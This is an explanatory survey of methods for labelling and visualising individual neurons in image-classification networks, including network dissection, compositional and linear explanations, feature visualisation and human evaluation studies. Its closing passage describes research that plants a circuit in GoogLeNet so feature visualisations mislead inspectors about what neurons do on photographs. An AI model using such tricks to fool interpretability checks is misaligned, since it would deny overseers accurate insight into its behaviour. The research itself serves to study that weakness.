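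### Finding the best formula

Beam search can't return to a formula it has dropped. If "table OR sink" scores well after two steps, the search may extend it to "(table OR sink) AND white". It then can't reach a better formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", if it has already dropped "white AND table". The earlier paper *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* made the search faster by estimating overlaps in advance, but its method guarantees the best result only among the formulas that the beam can reach.

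La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, remove this restriction by splitting the IoU into parts that are easy to bound. They call a labelled pixel unique if it has exactly one label and common if it has several. For a formula L, I is the number of its pixels on which the neuron is active, and E, for "extras", is the number on which it is not. If N is the total number of active pixels, then

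IoU = (I_unique + I_common) / (N + E_unique + E_common)

For "water" in the example, N is 500 and E is 1,500 − 200 = 1,300. If 120 of the 200 shared pixels are unique, the IoU is (120 + 80)/(500 + 1,300), which is again 0.11.

This is the same IoU as before, but its unique and common parts change differently as the formula grows. A unique pixel can't belong to two concepts, so OR adds the unique pixels of both, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps those of the first concept. The program can compute these numbers exactly without reading the masks again, but it can only compute limits for common pixels. If "water" shares 80 common pixels with the neuron and "river" shares 50, then "water OR river" shares at least 80, if all the river pixels are also water pixels, and at most 130, if none are.

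These limits give the highest and lowest possible IoU for each unfinished formula and its extensions. The search always continues with the formula that has the highest upper limit. If one formula is certain to reach 0.15 and another can't exceed 0.14 even when extended, the program discards the second and all its extensions. When no formulas are left to examine, the best one found is the best possible under the rules of the search. The concepts in a formula must all be different, they are added one at a time, and the experiments allow at most three. A formula like "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" is still impossible.

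With Broden's labels, beam search missed the best formula for 9 per cent of the neurons in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in an AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet-161. The beam held five formulas, half as many as Mu and Andreas used, so their results may contain fewer misses. The best formula usually contained different concepts from the one beam search had found, but its IoU was only slightly higher. Among the affected neurons, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in the AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. Formulas with different concepts can evidently fit a neuron almost equally well, which is a reason to interpret any one of them cautiously.

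Beam search and the optimal search sometimes returned formulas with the same concepts and the same IoU but different meanings. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the dataset provides no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes dining rooms only for flowers, and that exclusion can be tested on the images.

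On Broden, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per neuron in the ResNet-18, roughly as long as the ordinary beam search. A beam search guided by the new estimates took about two minutes. The optimal search becomes much slower for neurons with an IoU below 0.04, but La Rosa and Gilpin consider the best formula for such neurons of little interest. The optimal search guarantees the best fit to the labels, but the labels or the formula may still be wrong.

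### Masks from segmentation models

All these methods need images in which every concept is outlined, and few datasets have them. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) generate the outlines with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can find objects described in words even if its training didn't cover them. The user writes one or more lists of concepts, for example one of bird species and one of body parts, and the model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept in each list. The beam search for formulas then runs on these masks as it would on human-drawn ones. If a concept is missing, the user can add it to a list and generate new masks.

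They first tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using images from ADE20K, which come with masks drawn by people. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and explained each range separately. For the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human masks. Each IoU measures the fit to a different set of masks, so the higher value doesn't mean that the model's masks are more accurate. The two approaches agreed on only 56 per cent of the labels in this range.

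The method is more useful where there are no suitable outlines drawn by people. La Rosa and Gilpin examined 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species. A hundred participants rated from 1 to 5 how many of the concepts in the explanations were visible in the active areas, had the right level of detail and were relevant to the task. The open-vocabulary explanations scored 4.30 for relevance, compared with 2.59 for explanations from a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday concepts. The fixed-list explanations scored higher for visibility (3.83 against 3.32), probably because a general concept such as "bird" is easy to see in a picture of a bird.

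### When the label is wrong

Zhou and colleagues mention concepts missing from Broden, such as "the corner of a room", which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than any of the labels. A neuron that responds to such legs would overlap only slightly with "chair" and might not count as a detector. In other cases the method returns a related concept with an acceptable score. One neuron in La Rosa and Gilpin's scene network seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K does not label. Human and automatic masks both led to concepts such as "trade name", as found on shop signs. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concept to the list, it appeared in the explanation and the IoU rose.

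The wrong images can produce a high score for a meaningless label. When La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to explain the bird network, one neuron matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, higher than the score of any example used to illustrate the original method. The network had never learnt to recognise pool tables, and the label doesn't help explain how it tells birds apart.

Concepts that occur together are hard to tell apart by overlap. In the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, network dissection labelled one neuron "sky", while people described it as "blue". The people were almost certainly right, since a first-layer neuron depends on a patch of only a few pixels, which is too small to distinguish the sky from a blue wall. Photographs of blue walls and grey skies would show which label is right, but they have little effect on the IoU over the whole dataset if they are rare.

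The masks can also be wrong. The segmentation model often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines, which is easy to notice in the images. Inconsistent names are harder to notice. For one neuron, the human masks led to "CD player" and the automatic masks to "video player", probably for the same devices. Human annotators also don't always agree on whether something is a mountain or a hill. The enlarged activation map may be misaligned by a few pixels, which lowers the IoU most for small objects. A reader should therefore compare the masks with the active areas before accepting a label, including in images where the two do not overlap.

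## What is lost when activations are made binary

Network dissection and its extensions return the label that best fits one set of active pixels. A different threshold produces a different set, which can change the label. For example, the ten images from the section on thresholds include four dogs and two cats. If the top 20 per cent count as active, the neuron is active on two images, both of dogs. Its IoU is 2/4 = 0.50 for "dog" and 2/6 = 0.33 for "dog OR cat", so the label is "dog". If the mean is the threshold, the neuron is active on three dogs and a cat. Its IoU is then 3/5 = 0.60 for "dog" and 4/6 = 0.67 for "dog OR cat", so the label is "dog OR cat".

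Both calculations are correct, but each ignores some differences between activations. Image 8, which contains a cat, has the third-highest peak of the ten, 3.1, but the top-20-per-cent rule treats it the same as an image with a peak of 0. Under the mean rule, peaks of 2.0 and 6.0 both become 1.

### A ceiling on the IoU

The threshold also limits how high the IoU can be. Let f be the share of pixels on which the neuron is active and g the share that shows the concept. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

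IoU ≤ min(f, g) / max(f, g)

If a neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of pixels and a concept covers 5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/5 = 0.10. If the concept covers 20 per cent, the maximum is 0.025, which is below the cut-off of 0.04. No such neuron could then count as a detector for the concept, however closely its activations followed the concept. The same is true of any concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent or less than 0.02 per cent of the pixels.

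A neuron can therefore have a low IoU because its active area and the concept's area differ in size. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of pixels, all of them sky, and sky covers 20 per cent. Its purity is 100 per cent, but its IoU is 0.5/20 = 0.025, so it fails the cut-off. Suppose another neuron is also active on 0.5 per cent of pixels and its best concept covers 0.5 per cent, but only a tenth of each area overlaps with the other. Its purity is 10 per cent, but its IoU is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, so it passes.

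In practice, f and g refer only to images that have the relevant kind of label, such as textures, so f need not be 0.5 per cent. For example, if a tenth of all pixels are in images with texture labels and the neuron is active only in those images, f is 5 per cent, and a texture that covers 20 per cent of the pixels in those images could reach an IoU of 0.25. The maximum IoU therefore has to be calculated separately for each kind of label.

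The ceiling suggests that a lower threshold, which makes more pixels active, should favour concepts that cover a large area. This fits what La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco found in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, where lower thresholds favour colours and higher ones favour objects. They reject size as the explanation because the marked areas for colours and objects are similar on average. But the IoU depends on total areas over the whole dataset, and in Broden, the source of their labels, a typical colour occurs in far more images than a typical object.

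Their better argument is that equally large shares of the lowest and highest activations had different mixes of labels. The size of the active area can't explain that difference, so at least part of the change in labels must come from what the neuron responds to at different activation levels.

### Five ranges instead of one threshold

The method in the same paper, Clustered Compositional Explanations, gives a neuron a separate formula for each of five activation ranges. It works as follows:

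1. Collect all the neuron's activations on the probing dataset, leaving out zeros.
2. Sort them into five clusters of similar values with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Take the lowest and highest value in each cluster as the limits τ₁ and τ₂ of a range. A position counts as active in this range if τ₁ ≤ a(x, p) ≤ τ₂.
4. For each range, search for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

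Clustering the activations instead of dividing them into equal shares is meant to keep activations for the same concept together. With ten or fifteen clusters, fewer than about 30 per cent of the labels were new. Five searches per neuron would be slow with the original beam search, because it computed the exact IoU of about 39,700 formulas for an average neuron. Estimating overlaps in advance reduced this to about 130.

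La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. In the table, purity is the share of active pixels that the formula covers, and the hit rate is the share of the formula's pixels that are active. The last column gives the share of ranges whose formula was unspecific, which they judged from 128 random neurons.

| Activations | IoU | Purity | Hit rate | Unspecific |
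|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Top 0.5 per cent only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | – |

The lowest range has the highest IoU but the least informative formulas. Most are lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across neurons. La Rosa and colleagues found similar formulas for every range when they ran the method on untrained networks, and concluded that these are default labels that the search returns when activations are random. The high IoU is consistent with this, because a formula that covers many pixels will overlap with a widely active neuron by chance. If a neuron were active on a random third of all pixels and a formula covered half of the image area, the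 IoU would be 0.25.

In a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU, activations can be negative. Values near zero fell into the middle range, where 95 per cent of formulas were unspecific, compared with 5 per cent in both the lowest and the highest range. Strongly negative activations therefore seem to be about as specific as strongly positive ones, but a condition of the form "above T" misses the negative ones.

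In the activation ranges above those with default labels, formulas often became more specific as activations rose. For example, neuron 455 in the ResNet-18 matched streets in increasingly specific settings. Moderate activations also tended to surround the objects marked by strong activations. Part of this surrounding band may come from enlarging the maps, since interpolating between a peak and a neighbouring zero produces intermediate values regardless of what the image shows there.

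Other neurons had unrelated formulas in different activation ranges. Neuron 368 matched windmills in one, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85 per cent of the 128 neurons had unrelated concepts somewhere in their five formulas, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had found using only the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that this judgement is subjective. Five formulas also give a neuron more chances to seem polysemantic than one does, particularly if one of the five is usually a default list of colours.

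To see whether the network uses the lower ranges, they set the activations in one range at a time to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. Zeroing the lowest range changed 9.7 per cent of predictions, and zeroing each of the others changed 11.6 to 13.8 per cent. Zeroing only the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent. The few strongest activations therefore affected predictions about as much as a whole range of weaker ones, but the weaker ones also had a clear effect.

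### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this for single neurons. They ablated the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time by setting each to zero, and ran the network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image they compared the results with and without the neuron:

I(x) = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

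The loss is a penalty that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Both changes are fractions of the network's total over all images, and I(x) is positive if the neuron helps. They then sorted the images by the neuron's mean activation, from highest to lowest, and computed what they call Top Impact:

TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top share β of the images) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images)

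If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. Suppose the sizes of I(x) for ten sorted images are 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The top 20 per cent of images then account for (4 + 2)/10 = 60 per cent of the effect.

These are the averages for the neurons in the first layer, in the last group of layers and in the whole network:

| Images with the highest activation | First layer | Last group | All neurons |
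|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 strongest images account for only 1.5 per cent of the total effect, although this is between seven and eight times their proportional share. An explanation based on them may be right about those images but leave out nearly everything else the neuron does. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, so such an explanation leaves out more for early neurons.

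The measure probably understates the importance of strong activations, though. It adds up absolute values, so tiny changes in either direction accumulate over thousands of images. If removing a neuron changed the loss by 1 on ten images and by 0.001 on each of the other 49,990, the ten would account for only about 17 per cent of the total, even if none of the small changes affected a prediction. The table also can't be applied directly to network dissection, because the top 0.5 per cent of positions used there may be spread over a much larger share of the images.

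### Explaining a neuron as a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative leaves the activations as they are. A linear explanation predicts the neuron's mean activation from a few concepts, each with its own weight:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. For the ten images, with probabilities of 0 or 1 and peaks instead of means, the best-fitting weights are the average peaks for each animal:

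s(x) = 3.55 × dog + 2.0 × cat

The formula shows, without any choice of threshold, that the neuron responds to both animals and more strongly to dogs. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.76 with the actual peaks. It also loses information, because it predicts 3.55 for every dog although their peaks range from 1.4 to 6.0.

For a real neuron, a regression on the whole list of concepts first gives most of them a weight of zero. A search then adds concepts one at a time, trying the ten with the highest weights at each step, until the prediction no longer improves enough or the explanation has ten concepts. The probabilities come either from the image labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. Oikarinen and Weng fitted the explanations on 70 per cent of the probing dataset and tested them on another 20 per cent.

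Neuron 136 in the last group of layers, for example, activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, and its explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. At lower activations, many of the images show dogs and similar animals. The labels that other methods derived from its strongest activations omit the dogs.

In the ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on the test images was 0.12 for network dissection labels, 0.29 for linear explanations based on image labels, and 0.38 for those based on SigLIP. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the correlations were 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's mean, network dissection scored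 0.017 and the best linear explanations scored 0.073, so even the best explanations capture only a small part of what the rest of the network uses.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding binarisation, because the methods also differ in other ways. Linear explanations may contain up to ten concepts where network dissection has one, and the SigLIP version draws on a much longer list of concepts. Linear explanations are also fitted directly to predict whole-image activations, while network dissection matches concepts to the places in an image where the neuron activates. Linear explanations ignore position, which Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge is a limitation for lower layers.

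### What binarisation is good for

Binary claims are easier to check. For example, a single photograph of a lake can count against the claim that a neuron's activation exceeds 5 where there is water. A weight of 2.78 for snowmobiles is harder to check because the reader needs to know the scale of the neuron's activations to interpret it, and because the prediction is an average from which any one image may differ.

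A quantile threshold also makes neurons with different scales comparable, though this argument has lost some force, since correlations don't depend on scale either.

Logical rules need a threshold, but they can express exceptions that a weighted sum can't. For example, a neuron might give 1 for water that is not blue and 0 for everything else. To match it, a sum a + w × water + b × blue must give 0 when neither is present, so a = 0, and 0 for a blue wall, so b = 0. But then the sum gives the same value for blue water as for brown water. Adding a separate term for "blue water" would solve this, but that term is itself a logical combination.

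Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas with three concepts each give 15 concepts per neuron, which is hard to understand. This is a fair criticism if the five-range method is meant to describe neurons to readers, but it is less of a problem if the formulas are only used to check whether a simpler label holds across all five ranges.

### Retraining neurons to be fully on or off

Binarisation loses little if a neuron's activations are nearly binary already. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, retrained networks to bring this about. Their networks used tanh, so activations lay between −1 and 1. For each neuron, they computed the average size of its activation, r, ignoring the sign, and added a penalty for any difference from a target of ρ = 0.99:

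ρ ln(ρ / r) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ) / (1 − r))

The penalty is about 0.31 for r = 0.7 and 0.003 for r = 0.98. Its weight in the training objective started at zero and rose by 0.1 after every 1,000 passes through the data. If accuracy fell, the procedure restored the last acceptable weights and stopped. The penalty alone would allow a neuron to output 1 for every input, making it perfectly binary but useless, so the procedure relies on the accuracy check to prevent this.

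The experiments used small fully connected networks that computed twenty logical functions of 6 to 14 inputs. González and colleagues combined the penalty with pruning, which removes connections between neurons to make the rules shorter. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, lists the results for each function, and these are the averages:

| Retraining | Average size of activations | Connections removed |
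|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0% |
| Pruning only | 0.47 | 91% |
| Penalty, then pruning with the penalty | 0.88 | 57% |

Neurons with activations close to −1 or 1 carry less information each, so the network needs more connections, as the last column shows. Pruning alone moves activations away from −1 and 1, because each remaining neuron has to do more and uses intermediate values to do it. When González and colleagues allowed only zero as a threshold, the rules for networks that were only pruned became clearly less accurate. The rules for networks with the penalty did not lose significant accuracy, but neither did those for networks without any retraining. The experiment therefore supports the penalty mainly as a way to make pruning compatible with a single threshold.

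Even a retrained neuron can have more than two meaningful states. In one example, the rule for an output condition is "h is above 0.88 or at most −0.99", where h is the activation of a neuron in the second hidden layer. A threshold at zero would separate these two ranges, which the rule treats alike, and group each with in-between values that the rule excludes.

Retraining changes the network, which is the larger drawback for someone who wants to explain an existing one. The explanation then applies to the retrained network, whose neurons may have different roles. The method would also need changes for a ReLU, which has no upper limit and therefore no "fully on" state. González and colleagues did not test the method on images or convolutional networks.

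González also describes a way to reduce the number of levels without retraining. It replaces each of a neuron's activations with the nearest of a few typical values, and reduces the number of values as long as the network's accuracy holds. Applying this to a single neuron would directly test how much binarisation loses. If the accuracy holds with two values, a single threshold loses little that the network needs for its predictions, but if five are needed, a binary label omits information the network uses.

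### Repeating the explanation at several thresholds

A cheaper check needs only the recorded activations:

1. Choose the thresholds before looking at any labels, for example the top 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of positions.
2. At each threshold, record the best label and the runner-up, with their IoU, purity, hit rate and ceiling.
3. Do the same for an untrained copy of the network, to find out which labels the search returns by default.
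4. Where the best label changes, look at the images that became active between the two thresholds.
5. Publish each label together with the thresholds for which it holds.

Lowering the threshold adds weaker activations but keeps the stronger ones, so the two are mixed. For neuron 136, a low threshold would combine snow with dogs, while a range with an upper limit could show the dogs separately. A label may also change because beam search sometimes misses the best formula. The optimal search by La Rosa and Gilpin works for any activation range and can rule this out for formulas of up to three concepts.

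For the ten images, the result looks like this:

| T | Active images | IoU for "dog" | IoU for "dog OR cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 to below 6.0 | 10 | **0.25** | 0.17 |
| 3.1 to below 4.8 | 9 and 10 | **0.50** | 0.33 |
| 2.0 to below 3.1 | 8 to 10 | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| 1.4 to below 2.0 | 7 to 10 | 0.60 | **0.67** |
| 0.9 to below 1.4 | 6 to 10 | 0.80 | **0.83** |
| 0.5 to below 0.9 | 5 to 10 | 0.67 | **1.00** |
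| 0.2 to below 0.5 | 4 to 10 | 0.57 | **0.86** |
| 0 to below 0.2 | 3 to 10 | 0.50 | **0.75** |

The label is "dog" for thresholds of 3.1 or more and "dog OR cat" for all lower ones, with a perfect fit between 0.5 and 0.9. The change at 3.1 depends entirely on the cat in image 8, so a researcher should test the neuron on more cats before claiming that its strongest activations are specific to dogs.

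## Generating images that activate a neuron

Feature visualisation uses optimisation to produce a new image that activates a neuron strongly. This means it isn't limited to a list of concepts, as network dissection is, or to the contents of existing photographs, as averaged patches are. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the best-known version and applies it to every channel of GoogLeNet. The main alternative, which is much simpler, is to look at the photographs in the probing dataset that activate the neuron most.

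### Following the gradient

Training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualisation does the reverse. Let s(x) be the neuron's summary activation for image x, R(x) a penalty for implausible images, and λ the weight of this penalty. The method looks for the image x that maximises

s(x) − λ R(x)

It works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute s(x) − λ R(x).
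3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on this value.
4. Change all pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient: x ← x + η ∇(s(x) − λ R(x)), where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the value stops rising. An example in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,048 steps.

The 2 × 2 filter from the first section, which subtracts its left column from its right and has a bias of −2, shows this on a small scale. A patch with a brightness of 5 everywhere gives −2. The gradient is −1 for the two left pixels and 1 for the two right ones, so a step of 0.5 changes them to 4.5 and 5.5 and raises the value to 0. Each further step adds 2, until the left pixels are as dark and the right pixels as bright as the image format allows. The result is a vertical edge, which is what the filter detects. It helps to optimise the value before the ReLU, because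 after the ReLU the starting value and its gradient would both be 0 and the image would never change.

For a deeper neuron, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program must recompute it at every step. Different starting noise can then lead to different final images.

### Why the plain result looks like noise

Without a penalty or some other restriction, the final image for a deeper neuron usually looks like noise, although it activates the neuron strongly. One reason is that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in activation. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose a small change in any of them affects the activation by 0.001 times the size of the change. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, and nobody would see the difference. Zimmermann,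 Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, call the noise-like images adversarial patterns, after the small image changes that can make a network misclassify a photograph.

Strides add to the problem. If a filter of width 3 moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two placements of the filter and the others lie under only one. The gradient therefore tends to alternate from pixel to pixel, and this alternation builds up in the image over thousands of steps.

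### Keeping the noise out

The simplest remedy is to shift the image by a few random pixels before each step. *Learned Features* also mentions rotating and rescaling it. If the gradient adds stripes one pixel wide, with values of +1, −1, +1 and −1, it adds −1, +1, −1 and +1 after a shift of one pixel, and the two steps cancel. A pattern ten pixels wide survives because it hardly changes when shifted by one pixel. This works only if the pattern the neuron responds to also survives. That is a reasonable assumption for a dog's head, but random rotations can blur the preferred orientation of an edge detector, and shifts can remove a fine texture the neuron responds to.

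Another option is a penalty R(x) on differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise but also softens real edges.

Frequency-space parameters change the route to the final image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and in photographs the broad ones are much stronger. The program therefore optimises a coefficient c for each wave pattern, and divides it by the frequency f when it builds the image:

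x = sum over all f of (c_f / f) × wave_f

The division takes effect twice, in the gradient for c_f and again when the new c_f goes into the image. With plain gradient steps, a wave pattern therefore grows 1/f² times as fast as it would if the program changed the pixels directly, so a pattern ten times as fine grows a hundred times more slowly. Broad shapes appear first, but the coefficients can still describe any image, including noise, so this helps only if the optimisation stops before the fine patterns catch up.

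MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023, is stricter. Each wave pattern has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands lie. MACO fixes all magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases. This prevents fine patterns from becoming stronger than they are in an average photograph. Images with these magnitudes can still look unnatural, however. With random phases, they look like clouds. The constraint also works badly for some neurons, such as one that responds most to a regular grid, because an image of a grid contains a few very strong wave patterns and little else.

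A learned image generator restricts the result most. The generator G is a separate network trained to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic image x = G(z), and the program optimises z instead of the pixels. The result looks like a photograph, but the generator may add things that make no difference to the neuron. For example, if G has only learnt to draw whole birds, the image for a neuron that responds to feathers will show a whole bird.

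With every remedy, a reader has to work out which parts of the image come from the neuron and which come from the remedy. It helps to generate images with two different remedies, because a pattern that appears with both is less likely to come from a remedy.

### Several images for one neuron

A polysemantic neuron needs more than one image, but separate runs may all end in its strongest pattern. A diversity term counteracts this. The program optimises n images together and subtracts a penalty for every pair that looks alike:

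s(x₁) + … + s(xₙ) − λ × (sum of similarity(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs)

The right λ varies a lot, sometimes even between neurons in the same layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore search for it separately for each neuron. They start at 1 and multiply by ten until the images activate the neuron less strongly than the best photograph does. They then halve the remaining interval six times to find the largest λ that still works. Each batch of images took between two and ninety minutes on a graphics card.

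This procedure makes the images as different as the activation allows, even if the neuron responds to only one thing. For a neuron that responds to stripes of any colour, it might produce nine striped images in nine colours, which could make the neuron seem more complicated than it is.

### One position, the whole channel or a lower target

The choice of s(x) affects the picture as much as the penalty does. If s(x) is the activation at one position, only pixels in that position's receptive field have a gradient, so the pattern appears once and its size and layout are visible. If s(x) is the mean over the whole channel, the pattern repeats across the image. This suits textures, but for a neuron that responds to dogs' heads, the image may fill with overlapping snouts and eyes. The experiments with people described below all use the channel mean.

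For an output neuron, one can maximise either the logit (its value before the softmax) or the class probability. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so lowering the "cat" logit raises the probability of "dog" as much as raising the "dog" logit by the same amount. *Feature Visualization* warns that making the other classes less likely is often the easiest way to raise a class's probability.

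A third option is to choose a target t below the maximum and minimise (s(x) − t)². This is meant to find weaker patterns that images for the maximum can miss, such as the dogs that activate neuron 136 from the previous section less strongly than snow does. However, a faint picture of snow could also reach the lower target, so the optimisation need not find the dogs. Far more images can reach a target below the maximum, so something other than the target has to determine which of them the method returns.

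### Generated images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether generated images help people predict the activations of neurons in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one that activated the neuron strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the strong activation. Reference images at the sides, either generated or taken from ImageNet photographs, showed what the neuron responded to. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers.

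| Reference images | Correct with generated images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants did little better than chance, so the generated images clearly helped. Photographs helped more, and participants who saw them also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing neurons at random rather than for their clear visualisations made no significant difference.

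One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to tell people how neurons behave on natural images. That is a good answer for most uses, but the task has another limitation. A participant who sees nine dogs on one side can pick the photograph of a dog without knowing whether the neuron responds to the snout, the fur or the grass behind it. Generated images are supposed to be better at showing which of these features activates the neuron.

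### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualisations help people predict how changing an image affects a neuron's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

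Five groups of 50 online participants took part. Four groups saw nine reference images each: generated images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The fifth group saw none and chose correctly in 60 per cent of trials. The group with generated images reached 67 per cent (68 in the paper's summary), and the other three reached 66 to 67 per cent. The mixture was no better than either kind of image alone, although researchers often show both together.

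Simple rules came close to these results without any reference images. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63 per cent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. Participants who saw generated images scored about four percentage points higher than these rules, which ignore the neuron. The task may have been too coarse to show the full value of the generated images, since a large square often covers several features. Participants also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Even so, the experiment does not support the claim that generated images are better than photographs at showing people which part of an image matters.

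### Larger networks and less extreme images

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and researchers had tuned the method on it. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first kind of experiment with nine networks and 84 randomly chosen neurons from each. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two had been trained on 400 million images from the web. With photographs as references, participants were right in about 80 per cent of trials for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Generated images were less helpful than photographs for every network on which they tested both. Generated images were substantially more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which fits the explanation of the noise given above, but photographs were still far more helpful.

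The study also tested a harder version of the task for a normal ResNet-50 and one trained on web images. The strong test image came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top, with a matching change for the weak one. Accuracy fell almost to chance with generated images and also dropped sharply with photographs. Activations at the 99th percentile still count as strong under most of the threshold rules discussed earlier, so people evidently learn about the extreme end of a neuron's range from the reference images, but little about the rest.

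Such experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a test image q, let s₊(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references and s₋(q) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. With q₊ and q₋ for the strong and the weak test image, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

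σ(α × [(s₊(q₊) − s₋(q₊)) − (s₊(q₋) − s₋(q₋))])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average over 20 trials. The paper gives α as 0.16, but this is probably a divisor. DreamSim's similarities are cosines and can't exceed 1, so multiplying by 0.16 would limit the score to 0.65, while the reported averages run from 0.80 to 0.91.

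The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy for individual neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the randomness in people's answers allows. It also correctly predicted which untested neurons people would find easy or hard. Of 835 networks, GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. These results use photographs as references. In a smaller comparison using generated images, the score correlated at 0.95 with people's accuracy, but only for averages over whole networks.

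A high score means that the strong test images resemble the strong references, not that anyone has identified the feature they share. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its neurons respond to colour.

### Networks built to mislead

The generated images can also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that these images were unrelated to the neurons' behaviour on photographs.

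Their first method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose output neuron F responds to feathers and D to doughnuts. A separately trained classifier E gives 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualisation. With a large constant k, a simplified version of the circuit is

B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

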